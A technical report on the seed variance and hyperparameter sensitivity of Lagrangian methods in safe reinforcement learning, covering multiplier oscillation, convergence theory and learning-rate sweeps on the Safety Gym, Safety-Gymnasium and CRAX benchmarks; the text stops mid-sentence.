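# Seed variance and hyperparameter sensitivity of Lagrangian methods on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

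## The Lagrangian method and the benchmarks that test it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a neural network that steers a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour actions that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which the agent incurs when it does something harmful, such as driving into an obstacle. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost under a limit. Lagrangian methods do this by multiplying the cost by a weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, subtracting the result from the reward, and adjusting λ as the agent learns. The idea comes from classical optimisation and takes only a few lines of code, which is largely why researchers use it as a baseline for newer algorithms.

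### The constrained problem

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the standard formalism for safe exploration. A CMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward r and a cost c at every time step, and a cost limit d. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over one episode, meaning one attempt from reset to time limit, and the episodic cost is the same sum for costs. Averaged over many episodes of length T, they are

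$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big],$$

and the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

The constraint applies to the average cost per episode. With a limit of 25, a policy that has three episodes with zero cost and then one with a cost of 100 satisfies it exactly.

Some papers define both sums with a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks the weight of each later step. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) does so in its theory but uses the undiscounted episodic cost in its experiments. A steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps, but only to about 2.5 with a discount factor of 0.99. The limits and costs quoted below are undiscounted.

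### What the multiplier prices

Subtracting a fixed penalty for cost from the reward lets the agent be trained as usual, but Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark of that name, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under a fixed fine, reckless driving can be profitable if trips pay well enough. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine, λ, until the car meets that rate.

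In symbols, the Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,L(\pi,\lambda).$$

We can see that this is the same problem by fixing the policy and finding the non-negative λ that minimises L. If the policy's cost is over the limit, J_C − d is positive, and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the cost is under the limit, any positive λ increases L, so the minimum is at λ = 0, where L is the return. If the cost is exactly at the limit, L equals the return for every λ. The outer maximisation therefore picks the policy with the highest return among those that don't exceed the limit.

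In deep reinforcement learning nobody solves the inner problem exactly. The algorithm takes small steps, up the gradient of L for the policy and down the gradient for λ. Since the derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), the downward step is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big).$$

Here η is the multiplier learning rate and Ĵ_C is an estimate of the mean episodic cost. The gradient update raises λ when cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when cost is below the limit. λ stays the same only when cost equals the limit, or when cost is below the limit and λ is already zero.

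λ is measured in units of return per unit of cost. At λ = 0.5, a shortcut through a danger zone that adds 10 to the episodic cost has to bring more than 5 extra points of return before the training objective favours it. At a solution where the limit actually binds, the gradients satisfy ∇J_R = λ∇J_C, so λ is also roughly the return that the designer would gain by loosening the limit by one unit.

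### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turned out better than expected, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. PPO-Lagrangian applies PPO to reward minus λ times cost.

Each iteration starts with the current policy acting in the environment for a batch of episodes. Ray and colleagues collected 30 episodes of 1,000 steps per batch for their simpler robots, so a training run of 10 million steps contains about 333 iterations. The algorithm averages the episodic cost over the batch to get Ĵ_C. This estimate is noisy because the batch contains only a few dozen episodes and the obstacles are in different places in each.

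How much a given learning rate changes λ depends on the optimiser. The code example in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe-learning algorithms, has a cost limit of 25, a measured cost of 50, a starting λ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. A plain gradient update would take λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876. SafePO instead uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the first step is about 0.035 regardless of how far the cost exceeds the limit.

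The algorithm then estimates how each action affected reward and cost. Two neural networks, called critics, predict future reward and future cost from any state. An action's reward advantage A_R is the reward that followed it minus the reward critic's prediction, and its cost advantage A_C is defined the same way for cost. Stooke and colleagues keep the critics separate because λ can change quickly, and a single critic trained on the combined signal would be out of date every time it did.

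Finally, the algorithm combines the two advantages and updates the policy. SafePO computes

$$A=\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

For an action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1, the combined value is 0.5 at λ = 1, so the update makes the action more likely, but −0.25 at λ = 3, so the update makes it less likely. PPO runs several passes of gradient steps on these values. It also clips the objective, which removes any gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction (0.2 in SafePO) from its value at the start of the batch. PPO then collects the next batch with the new policy.

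The division by 1 + λ is meant to keep learning stable. Without it, the policy gradient ∇J_R − λ∇J_C grows with λ, and Stooke and colleagues warn that a large λ can then change the network's parameters so much in one update that learning breaks down. After the division, reward has a weight of 1/(1+λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1+λ), which always sum to one. As λ grows, weight shifts from reward to cost. At λ = 9, for example, the reward gradient gets a tenth of the weight and the cost gradient nine tenths. For any given λ, the division does not change the best policy, because dividing an objective by a positive constant does not move its maximum.

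Several other methods differ from this loop in only one place. TRPO-Lagrangian replaces PPO with TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), an older algorithm that limits policy changes in a different way. PID-Lagrangian changes only the rule for updating λ. Stooke and colleagues introduced it because the gradient update tends to make cost and λ oscillate. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates a penalty coefficient from scratch at each policy update instead of learning a multiplier. Ray and colleagues found it worse than the Lagrangian methods at keeping to the limit.

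### The benchmarks and the code

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. It runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo and has three robots. Point moves in a plane with one actuator for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. The robot must reach a series of positions in the Goal task, press whichever button is highlighted in Button, and move a box to a target in Push. It must also avoid things such as hazards (danger zones on the floor that it can pass through), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The robot senses them through coarse simulated lidar, and the layout changes at random in every episode so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

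Each combination of robot and task comes at three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, which makes 9 unconstrained environments and 18 constrained ones. PointGoal1, for example, is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. Cost is 1 for every step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so a cost limit of 25 allows unsafe interactions in 2.5% of steps on average.

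Safety Gym's environments supply the cost signal but leave that limit to the user. Ray and colleagues chose 25 and most later work followed them, but Stooke and colleagues also ran Doggo tasks with limits from 50 to 200, so two results on the same environment can be for different constrained problems. Ray and colleagues recommend recording the final policy's return and episodic cost, plus the average cost per step over all of training, because an agent that ends up safe may have often behaved unsafely while learning.

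Safety Gym depended on a Python interface to MuJoCo that stopped receiving updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite without that interface and added new tasks and two navigation robots, Ant and Racecar. It also adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating too much as they moved, so scores for Point and Car in the two suites come from slightly different robots. For this report's purposes, the most used addition is the velocity tasks, in which standard MuJoCo bodies such as Ant, Hopper and Humanoid earn reward for running and incur cost for running too fast. These tasks have no obstacles to rearrange, so there is much less randomness from one episode to the next.

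SafePO, the library with the λ code above, was released with Safety-Gymnasium and contains 16 algorithms, each in its own file. OmniSafe, a second library largely from the same group, has its own PPO-Lagrangian. OpenAI had already published a third implementation, in Safety Starter Agents, alongside Safety Gym. "PPO-Lagrangian" in a results table can refer to any of these or to a version written for a single paper.

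The newest suite is CRAX (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which runs simulation and training on a graphics processor (GPU). It has eight tasks at three levels. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity are based on Safety-Gymnasium, while Height, Lift, Pathway and Reach are new. In Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk with certain feet off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation takes two weeks on one GPU and that the equivalent on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. They used the speed to run ten seeds per result, compared with three for Ray and colleagues.

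Tomilin and colleagues kept the limit of 25, but its strictness varies across CRAX because episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps depending on the task. If every unsafe step cost 1, the limit would allow one unsafe step in 8 in the shortest episodes and one in 80 in the longest. In several tasks, however, the cost grows with how far the robot intrudes on a hazard. They also deliberately made the inherited navigation tasks harder, and they warn that scores on those tasks are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium numbers.

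### Seeds, hyperparameters and table entries

The seed is the number that starts the formula a computer uses to produce random numbers. In a training run, it determines the initial weights of the networks, the obstacle layouts, and the actions the agent samples from its policy. Two runs that differ only in their seed therefore end up with different policies. Seed variance is the spread of final results across such runs.

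A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes before training starts. PPO's hyperparameters in SafePO's documentation include a batch size of 64, a discount factor of 0.99, a clip of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.0003 for the policy network. The Lagrangian part adds the starting value of λ and the multiplier learning rate, which controls how fast λ changes. λ itself is not a hyperparameter, since the algorithm changes it throughout training. The method's main appeal over a fixed penalty is that the researcher no longer has to guess the penalty.

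Now suppose a results table lists "return 22.8 ± 1.9, cost 25.5 ± 0.6". The first number in each pair is the mean over seeds, and the number after ± is usually the standard deviation, which for n seeds with results x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄ is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

Three seeds with returns of 20.9, 22.8 and 24.7 and costs of 24.9, 25.5 and 26.1 would produce this entry. One policy would meet the cost limit of 25, and the other two would slightly exceed it.

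The standard deviation measures how much results vary between runs. The precision of the estimated mean also depends on the number of seeds. If results are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the mean cost is about 24.0 to 27.0 with three seeds, so the method may well satisfy the limit on average. With ten seeds and the same ± 0.6, the interval is about 25.1 to 25.9, so the method probably exceeds the limit slightly. The interval for the return with three seeds is much wider, at roughly 18.1 to 27.5, and a rival method's return of 25 would be well within it.

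Papers report variation differently, so the meaning of ± needs checking in each one. Tomilin and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals, which, unlike standard deviations, shrink systematically as seeds are added. Ji and colleagues give no ± in their main results tables. They divide return by that of unconstrained PPO and cost by the limit, so a cost of 25.5 under a limit of 25 would appear as 1.02.

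A typical paper reports, from a handful of seeds, that a new method earns more return than PPO-Lagrangian at about the same cost, and credits the difference to how the new method handles the constraint. The same difference could also come from a badly chosen multiplier learning rate in the baseline, from ordinary PPO settings unrelated to safety, from a lucky set of seeds, or from a scoring rule that counts a cost of 25.5 as a failure and 24.9 as a success. To judge how far to trust published comparisons, we need to know how large these other effects are relative to the reported differences, and which rankings still hold after accounting for them.

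## Why the multiplier oscillates and cost overshoots

Under the gradient update, λ is in effect a running sum of past violations, so it grows for as long as cost is above the limit, even when cost is falling quickly. λ therefore peaks just as cost gets back down to the limit. Cost is still falling at that point because λ is larger than the value that would hold it steady, so cost drops below the limit. λ then shrinks until cost has climbed back to the limit. By that time λ is too small, and cost overshoots again.

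When cost swings regularly around the limit, λ follows a quarter of a cycle behind, because λ is set from the accumulated error and the integral of a sine wave is another sine wave shifted by 90 degrees. Engineers call such a rule an integral controller, and this phase shift is a familiar symptom of a badly tuned one. Stooke and colleagues show the pattern in a training run on DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200, where cost and λ oscillated 90 degrees apart throughout. They also saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in a majority of Safety Gym environments.

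When the limit is binding, some violation is unavoidable under this rule even without oscillation, unless λ starts high enough. Suppose λ starts at zero and has to reach λ* before the agent respects the limit. Since λ rises only after batches whose measured cost exceeds the limit, the cumulative violation must be at least λ*/η.

### The oscillator equation

In 1988 Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, showed that a learned multiplier turns gradient descent into a damped oscillator. Their problem is to minimise a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. For safe reinforcement learning, x is the list of the policy network's parameters, f is minus the return, and g is the cost minus the limit. In continuous time the two updates are

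$$\dot{x}=-\nabla f-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \dot{\lambda}=\alpha g,$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training and α is the multiplier learning rate. Differentiating the first equation with respect to time gives

$$\ddot{x}=-(\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g)\,\dot{x}-\dot{\lambda}\,\nabla g.$$

Here ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how a function curves. Replacing the rate of change of λ with αg leaves a single equation:

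$$\ddot{x}+A\dot{x}+\alpha g\,\nabla g=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g.$$

A weight on a spring obeys the same kind of equation. The term αg∇g is the spring, which pulls x towards the constraint more strongly the further away it is. Aẋ is friction, and ẍ is inertia, which comes from λ changing. With a fixed penalty, the equation would have no second derivative, and x would descend and stop.

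Whether the oscillation dies out depends on A, the damping matrix. We can define an energy, as in physics, and work out how it changes:

$$E=\tfrac12|\dot{x}|^2+\tfrac12\alpha g^2,\qquad \dot{E}=-\dot{x}^{\top}A\,\dot{x}.$$

If A is positive definite, meaning that ẋᵀAẋ is positive for every direction of movement, the system loses energy whenever x moves. Platt and Barr prove that the system then settles at a point that satisfies the constraint if x and λ stay bounded, but their proof does not rule out many large swings before it settles. A is always positive definite when the objective is a bowl-shaped quadratic and the constraint is piecewise linear.

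The condition can fail even on small problems. When Platt and Barr used the method to recover a codeword from a noisy signal, the objective was linear, so ∇²f was zero, and the oscillations never died down. They had to add a quadratic penalty on violations to make the method converge. In deep reinforcement learning, the return is not a concave function of the network's parameters, so A may have directions in which movement adds energy. The theorem therefore explains the oscillation but doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

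### A worked example

Suppose that the policy has a single parameter x, which equals its episodic cost. Without a penalty the agent would settle at a cost of 50, and the return falls off on either side with curvature a = 0.2, so f = 0.1(x − 50)². The limit is 25, so g = x − 25. The constraint is linear and adds no curvature, which makes A simply 0.2:

$$\ddot{x}+0.2\,\dot{x}+\alpha(x-25)=0.$$

At equilibrium, x is 25 and λ is 0.2 × (50 − 25) = 5. The damping ratio is a/(2√α), and the system oscillates when it is below 1. With α = 0.25, the ratio is 0.2, and each swing is about 53% as large as the one before. If training starts at a cost of 50 with λ = 0, the turning points and crossings are as follows.

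| Time | Cost | λ | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | start |
| 3.6 | 25 | 13.7 | λ peaks |
| 6.4 | 11.8 | 7.6 | cost is lowest |
| 10.0 | 25 | 0.4 | λ is lowest |
| 12.8 | 31.9 | 3.6 | cost peaks again |
| 16.4 | 25 | 7.4 | λ peaks again |

λ reaches its correct value of 5 after only 0.8 time units. But cost is still 48 then, so λ goes on rising to nearly three times that value. When cost hits its minimum of 11.8, λ is still above 5. The lag between the peaks of cost and λ is 3.6 out of a cycle of 12.8, or about 100 degrees, slightly more than 90 because the swings are shrinking.

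Raising λ from 0 to 5 requires a cumulative violation of at least 5/0.25 = 20, in units of cost times training time. The actual total is about 94, and nearly all of the difference comes from overshoot. The swings below the limit also reduce return, which is 83 points lower at a cost of 11.8 than at 25.

### What deep reinforcement learning adds

The example has an exact cost, a fixed objective and a smooth response to λ. A real training run has none of these.

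The cost estimate is noisy, and λ accumulates the noise along with the signal. If episodic costs have a standard deviation of 30, the mean of a 30-episode batch will typically be off by 5 or 6. These errors keep pushing λ away from equilibrium, and the policy changes in response, so a system that would otherwise settle can keep oscillating indefinitely.

The estimate can also be out of date. Stooke and colleagues updated the policy after every 128 steps in each of 104 parallel environments, while an episode lasts 1,000 steps. An episode that ends in the current batch therefore began seven or eight updates earlier, and much of its cost comes from older policies. Updating λ with Adam, as SafePO does, adds further delay. With its usual settings, Adam steps along an average of roughly the last ten gradients, so λ can keep rising for several batches after cost has fallen below the limit.

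The policy is also only partly optimised for the current λ. Stooke and colleagues point out that λ may therefore move away from its optimal value even if it starts there. In the worked example, starting λ at 5 instead of 0 raises its peak slightly, to about 14.5, because cost still starts at 50 and takes time to fall.

The λ needed to keep cost at 25 can increase during training as the agent gets better at the task. A robot that has just learned to walk towards goals will run into more hazards than one that can barely move. Since λ only rises while measured cost is over the limit, cost has to stay above the limit on average for as long as the required λ keeps growing. If the unconstrained optimum in the worked example rose by 10 per time unit instead of staying at 50, cost would settle at 33 and stay there without oscillating.

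The floor at λ = 0 prevents a long spell below the limit from making λ negative, which would reward the agent for incurring cost. But a λ of zero puts no restraint on cost, and λ can't rise until measured cost has crossed the limit, so a run that hits the floor starts each new cycle much as it started the first. Noise in the cost estimates also stops cancelling out at the floor, because a low estimate leaves λ at zero while a high one raises it.

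OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a page in that library's documentation, plots the cost of individual episodes during training runs of 10 million steps on four tasks, with five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung widely and reached high extremes, which the *Case Study* attributes to the difficulty of choosing the initial value and learning rate of λ. The evidence for that explanation is weak. The plots pool all episodes, so they mix changes in the policy with random differences in obstacle layout, and they omit points more than three standard deviations from the mean. CPO, which has no learned multiplier, also fluctuated, though less.

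### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Several theorems show that Lagrangian methods eventually find the right answer. The most basic result is that searching over λ can solve the original problem even though it isn't convex. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for bounded rewards when some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The minimum of the maximised Lagrangian over λ then equals the highest return achievable within the limit. If the policy is a neural network, a gap remains, but it shrinks in proportion to the network's error in representing policies.

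Paternain and colleagues' algorithm trains a nearly optimal policy for the current λ, takes one gradient step on λ, and repeats. It needs at most (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηε) λ steps, where ε is the desired accuracy, but reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, which grows with η and with the error in each trained policy. In a small grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, solving for the best policy exactly at every step made the gap vanish, while a single policy-gradient step reduced it more slowly. Training to near-optimality before every λ update usually takes too much computation, as they acknowledge, and PPO-Lagrangian doesn't do it.

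Two-timescale results cover the cheaper approach, in which the policy and λ change together. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, introduced the analysis for reinforcement learning. As Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, summarise it, λ converges to its optimum if the policy and critic learn on faster timescales than λ. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended this to policies with general parameters, such as neural networks. Their step sizes, η_λ for the multiplier and η_θ for the policy, must satisfy

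$$\sum_k\eta_\lambda(k)=\sum_k\eta_\theta(k)=\infty,\qquad \sum_k\big(\eta_\lambda(k)^2+\eta_\theta(k)^2\big)<\infty,\qquad \frac{\eta_\lambda(k)}{\eta_\theta(k)}\to 0.$$

The first condition lets the updates travel any distance, and the second makes the noise average out. The third makes λ change so slowly relative to the policy that the proof can treat it as constant while the policy converges. This removes the interaction that causes the oscillation, but only as training time goes to infinity. The algorithm then converges to a fixed point that may not be globally optimal, and that point is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only under the assumption that every local minimum of the cost does.

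Practical implementations depart from these conditions. In their robot experiments, Tessler and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy. They decayed the multiplier's rate by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each update "in order to avoid oscillations". Even a million updates would lower the rate by only 0.1%, so it was effectively constant and didn't satisfy the second or third condition. Average torque was supposed to stay below 25%, but the final policies slightly exceeded this limit on three of the six robots, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%.

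A slow multiplier is also a problem because, as Stooke and colleagues note, many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. They want every policy during training to respect the limit, which is a much stronger requirement than the one covered by the convergence proofs.

Other guarantees apply to averages over training. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses the average violation across episodes in multi-agent problems, assuming Slater's condition and a bounded error in each policy. In such an average, episodes below the cost limit can offset episodes that exceed it.

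Suppose a robot can take a shortcut, with return 20 and cost 50, or a detour, with return 10 and cost 0. Under a cost limit of 25, the best policy takes each route half the time, for an average return of 15. At λ = 0.2, both routes are worth 10 after the penalty, so the robot has no reason to prefer this mixture to either route alone. The shortcut is better if λ is slightly lower, and the detour is better if λ is slightly higher. Gradient updates can therefore switch the robot back and forth between costs of 50 and 0 while λ stays very close to its correct value of 0.2 and the average cost over training approaches 25.

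*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a general problem. Return and cost are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so they have no curvature in those frequencies and the damping matrix is zero. On the simplest problem of this type, ordinary gradient steps spiral outwards at any learning rate. PPO adjusts network parameters rather than frequencies, so it may get some damping from curvature in the parameters, but no theorem guarantees it.

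In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction and add that an asymptotic guarantee permits oscillation and overshoot in any finite time. They prove that the current policy itself converges if the algorithm adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a small quadratic term in λ. These two terms supply the missing curvature. With a slightly stricter limit, the last policy does not violate the constraint, although earlier ones still can. PPO-Lagrangian's usual update for λ does not include the quadratic term.

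Averaging over seeds can also hide the oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to move forward while keeping its height below various limits. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over seeds, but a single run swung between walking normally and lying on the ground, often ending at one of these extremes. If the runs are at different points in their cycles, their highs and lows cancel in the mean. These timing differences also increase the spread of final results, because each run's score depends on where in its cycle training stopped.

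## Multiplier learning rate and initial value

Published findings on the multiplier learning rate seem to conflict. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that λ oscillated in their Lagrangian baselines and that a higher multiplier learning rate could degrade performance "dramatically". They recommend a rate far below the policy's, and used 0.00001 for λ and 0.0003 for the policy. Stooke and colleagues saw nearly the opposite on DoggoGoal2 with a cost limit of 50. As they raised the rate, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller until they disappeared, although return eventually fell.

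Both findings can be right. To see how, we need to separate swings in cost from swings in λ and account for the agent still learning the task while λ adjusts.

### What a faster multiplier does in the oscillator

In the worked example from the previous section, where the return has curvature a = 0.2, the swings shrink in proportion to exp(−at/2) whatever the multiplier learning rate α, as long as the system oscillates. Raising α lowers the damping ratio a/(2√α), so each swing is closer in size to the one before, but each swing also takes less time, and the two effects cancel. A higher learning rate therefore produces more swings in the same settling time.

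The example also assumes that the unconstrained optimum stays at a cost of 50. In a real run it tends to rise as the agent gets better at the task. Neither paper makes the following calculation, but it is a small extension of the example. If the optimum rises at a constant rate v, the policy follows ẋ = −a(x − 50 − vt) − λ, and differentiating gives

$$\ddot{x}+a\dot{x}+\alpha(x-25)=av.$$

Once the initial swings die out, ẋ and ẍ are zero and the cost stays above the limit by av/α. This happens because λ has to grow at a rate of av to hold the agent back, and the gradient update makes it grow that fast only if the excess cost is av/α. Quadrupling α therefore cuts the lasting violation to a quarter.

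Slow ups and downs in reward learning behave similarly. If the unconstrained optimum swings by ±M at frequency ω, the cost swings by

$$\frac{M\,a\omega}{\sqrt{(\alpha-\omega^2)^2+a^2\omega^2}},$$

which is roughly proportional to 1/α when the disturbance is slow. The table shows both effects for a = 0.2. The fourth column assumes that the optimum rises by 10 per time unit, and the last that it swings by ±10 over a cycle of 63 time units.

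| α | Cycle length | Size of each swing relative to the last | Lasting excess cost | Cost swing from slow disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 27.4 | 25% | 32 | ±3.6 |
| 0.25 | 12.8 | 53% | 8 | ±0.8 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 73% | 2 | ±0.2 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 85% | 0.5 | ±0.05 |

A higher multiplier learning rate would remove swings in cost caused by uneven progress on the task, but not swings caused by the multiplier itself. The quarter-cycle lag between cost and λ doesn't distinguish the two, because λ integrates the cost and an integral lags by a quarter of a cycle whatever the cause of the swings.

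Drift is therefore only part of the explanation for the DoggoGoal2 result, and λ probably explains the rest. On DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200, Stooke and colleagues compared learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1 for λ over 40 million steps. At 0.1, the smoothed cost curve no longer oscillated, but the weight on cost, u = λ/(1+λ), jumped between its extremes during the first 500 iterations, and long-term return was lower. They attribute the lower return to the fluctuating multiplier, because the agent learns almost nothing about the task in iterations where u is near 1.

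In the oscillator, λ swings about √α times as much as cost, so a cost swing of 10 goes with a λ swing of 5 at α = 0.25 and 20 at α = 4. Cost would follow these larger swings in the oscillator. In PPO-Lagrangian, u cannot exceed 1 and clipping limits how far the policy moves in one iteration, so cost has little time to respond before λ reverses. This would produce the observed smooth cost curve and violently fluctuating λ.

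### What the sweeps measured

Stooke and colleagues varied the multiplier learning rate over several orders of magnitude in four environments: PointGoal1 (limit 25), CarButton1 (50), DoggoGoal2 (50) and DoggoButton1 (200). They measured final return and cumulative violation over training, and each plotted point is an average over four runs. Adding a proportional term reduced cumulative violation in all four environments at rates below 0.1. At higher rates, the integral term was fast enough to dominate.

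Zhang and colleagues provide more limited evidence, from rather different algorithms. They swept the rate for two off-policy methods, which learn from a stored pool of past experience instead of only the latest batch. They ran one, which uses a single λ, on the Car-SpeedLimit task. They ran the other, Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses a neural network to predict a separate multiplier for every state, on the MetaDrive driving simulator. They report learning curves without summary numbers and don't state how many seeds the sweeps used. A high rate harmed Feasible Actor-Critic the most. It's unclear how much of this applies to PPO-Lagrangian with one λ.

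Their advice to keep the multiplier's learning rate far below the policy's also compares two numbers with different units. The rate for λ multiplies an amount of cost, while the policy's rate multiplies a gradient with respect to network parameters. The convergence theorems avoid this problem because they require the ratio of the two rates to go to zero, a condition that doesn't depend on the units. When the rates are fixed, using 0.00001 for λ and 0.0003 for the policy doesn't by itself show that λ moves slowly.

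The CRAX sweep by Tomilin and colleagues is the most recent. They trained PPO-Lagrangian at multiplier learning rates of 3, 10 and 30 on three level 1 tasks, using three seeds and 500 million steps for each run. Each cell shows return, then cost, and the cost limit is 25.

| Task | Rate 3 | Rate 10 | Rate 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 34.5, 24.5 | 34.4, 24.9 | 34.1, 25.0 |
| Point Push | 32.1, 25.2 | 39.4, 25.1 | 23.7, 24.9 |
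| Reacher Reach | 56.8, 24.0 | 50.7, 22.3 | 40.6, 28.3 |

Cost stayed within 3 of the limit in eight of the nine cells. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that cost is largely insensitive to these settings, but final cost is what the rate should affect least. If the limit binds, any rate will bring average cost to about 25 given enough time. The rate mainly determines how much the agent violates the limit before then, which they don't report for the sweep. The sweep also varies the rate by only a factor of 10, while the two rates compared on DoggoButton1 alone differ by a factor of 100.

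Return was lowest at a rate of 30 on all three tasks, which agrees with the loss of return at high rates in Safety Gym. But the differences are small compared with the noise. On Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian at a rate of 3 had a return of 56.8 with the three seeds of the sweep and 100.2 with the ten seeds of the main CRAX results.

### Why published rates are not comparable

Learning rates of 3 and 0.00001 are not directly comparable because they apply to different update rules. According to their list of settings, Tomilin and colleagues divide the limit by the episode length and update λ from the cost per step. A cost that exceeds the limit by 25 over a 1,000-step episode is an excess of 0.025 per step, so a rate of 3 raises λ by 0.075.

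This also means that the same learning rate changes λ at different speeds on different CRAX tasks. Episodes last 200 steps in Reach, 1,000 in Goal and 2,000 in Push, so an excess cost of 25 per episode moves λ by 0.375 in Reach but only 0.0375 in Push. In the sweep, the effective learning rate on episodic cost ranged from 0.015 to 0.15 on Reach, 0.003 to 0.03 on Goal and 0.0015 to 0.015 on Push. Cost clearly exceeded the limit in only one of the nine cells, reaching 28.3 on Reacher Reach, and that cell had the highest effective rate.

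SafePO and OmniSafe both update λ with the Adam optimiser by default. When the cost exceeds its limit by a steady amount, Adam moves λ by about the learning rate at each update, whether the excess is 5 or 100. Spoor and colleagues, who used OmniSafe, write the update as a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.035. With an excess of 25, plain gradient steps would raise λ by 1 within two updates. Adam would take about 29 updates, or about 580,000 environment steps at their 20,000 steps per update.

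The next table shows how much each rule changes λ in one update if cost exceeds the limit by a steady 25 per 1,000-step episode.

| Study | Stated rate | Quantity the rule uses | Change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues | 0.001 and 0.1 | Excess episodic cost | 0.025 and 2.5 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 0.035 | Excess episodic cost, normalised by Adam | About 0.035 |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 3 | Excess cost per step | 0.075 |
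| Zhang and colleagues | 0.00001 | Excess discounted cost, as predicted by the critic | 0.000025 |

Off-policy methods update far more often, so the last rate in the table, though the lowest stated, can produce one of the faster multipliers. If λ changes once per environment step, it rises by 0.5 over 20,000 steps, compared with 0.035 in the runs by Spoor and colleagues. The first row is uncertain by a factor of ten, because Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 without saying whether it applies to the cost that updates λ.

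Adam also makes λ rise and fall at different speeds. It divides an average of the gradient over about ten updates by an estimate of the gradient's size over about a thousand, so a large early violation keeps later steps small for a long time. Suppose cost is 75 above the limit for 30 updates and then stays 5 below it. λ keeps rising for another 25 updates, until the average gradient turns negative, and then at first falls only about a tenth as fast as it rose. Plain gradient steps would start lowering λ immediately, though also more slowly than they raised it, because cost is only 5 below the limit after being 75 above it.

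A paper that gives only "multiplier learning rate 0.035" leaves out most of what determines how fast λ moves. A reader also needs to know the optimiser, the number of environment steps per update, the scale of the rewards, and whether the update uses cost per episode, cost per step or a critic's prediction.

### Reward scale and gradient-ratio scaling

Since λ is measured in return per unit of cost, multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the required λ by 10. The best policy doesn't change, but at the old learning rate λ takes longer to reach the required value. To reproduce the original training run, we would have to multiply both the initial λ and the learning rate by 10. Within a single run, the balance between reward and cost can also shift as the agent improves, so the same learning rate may be fast early in training and slow later.

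Stooke and colleagues addressed this by rescaling the cost gradient. At each iteration k they compute the ratio of the two gradients' sizes,

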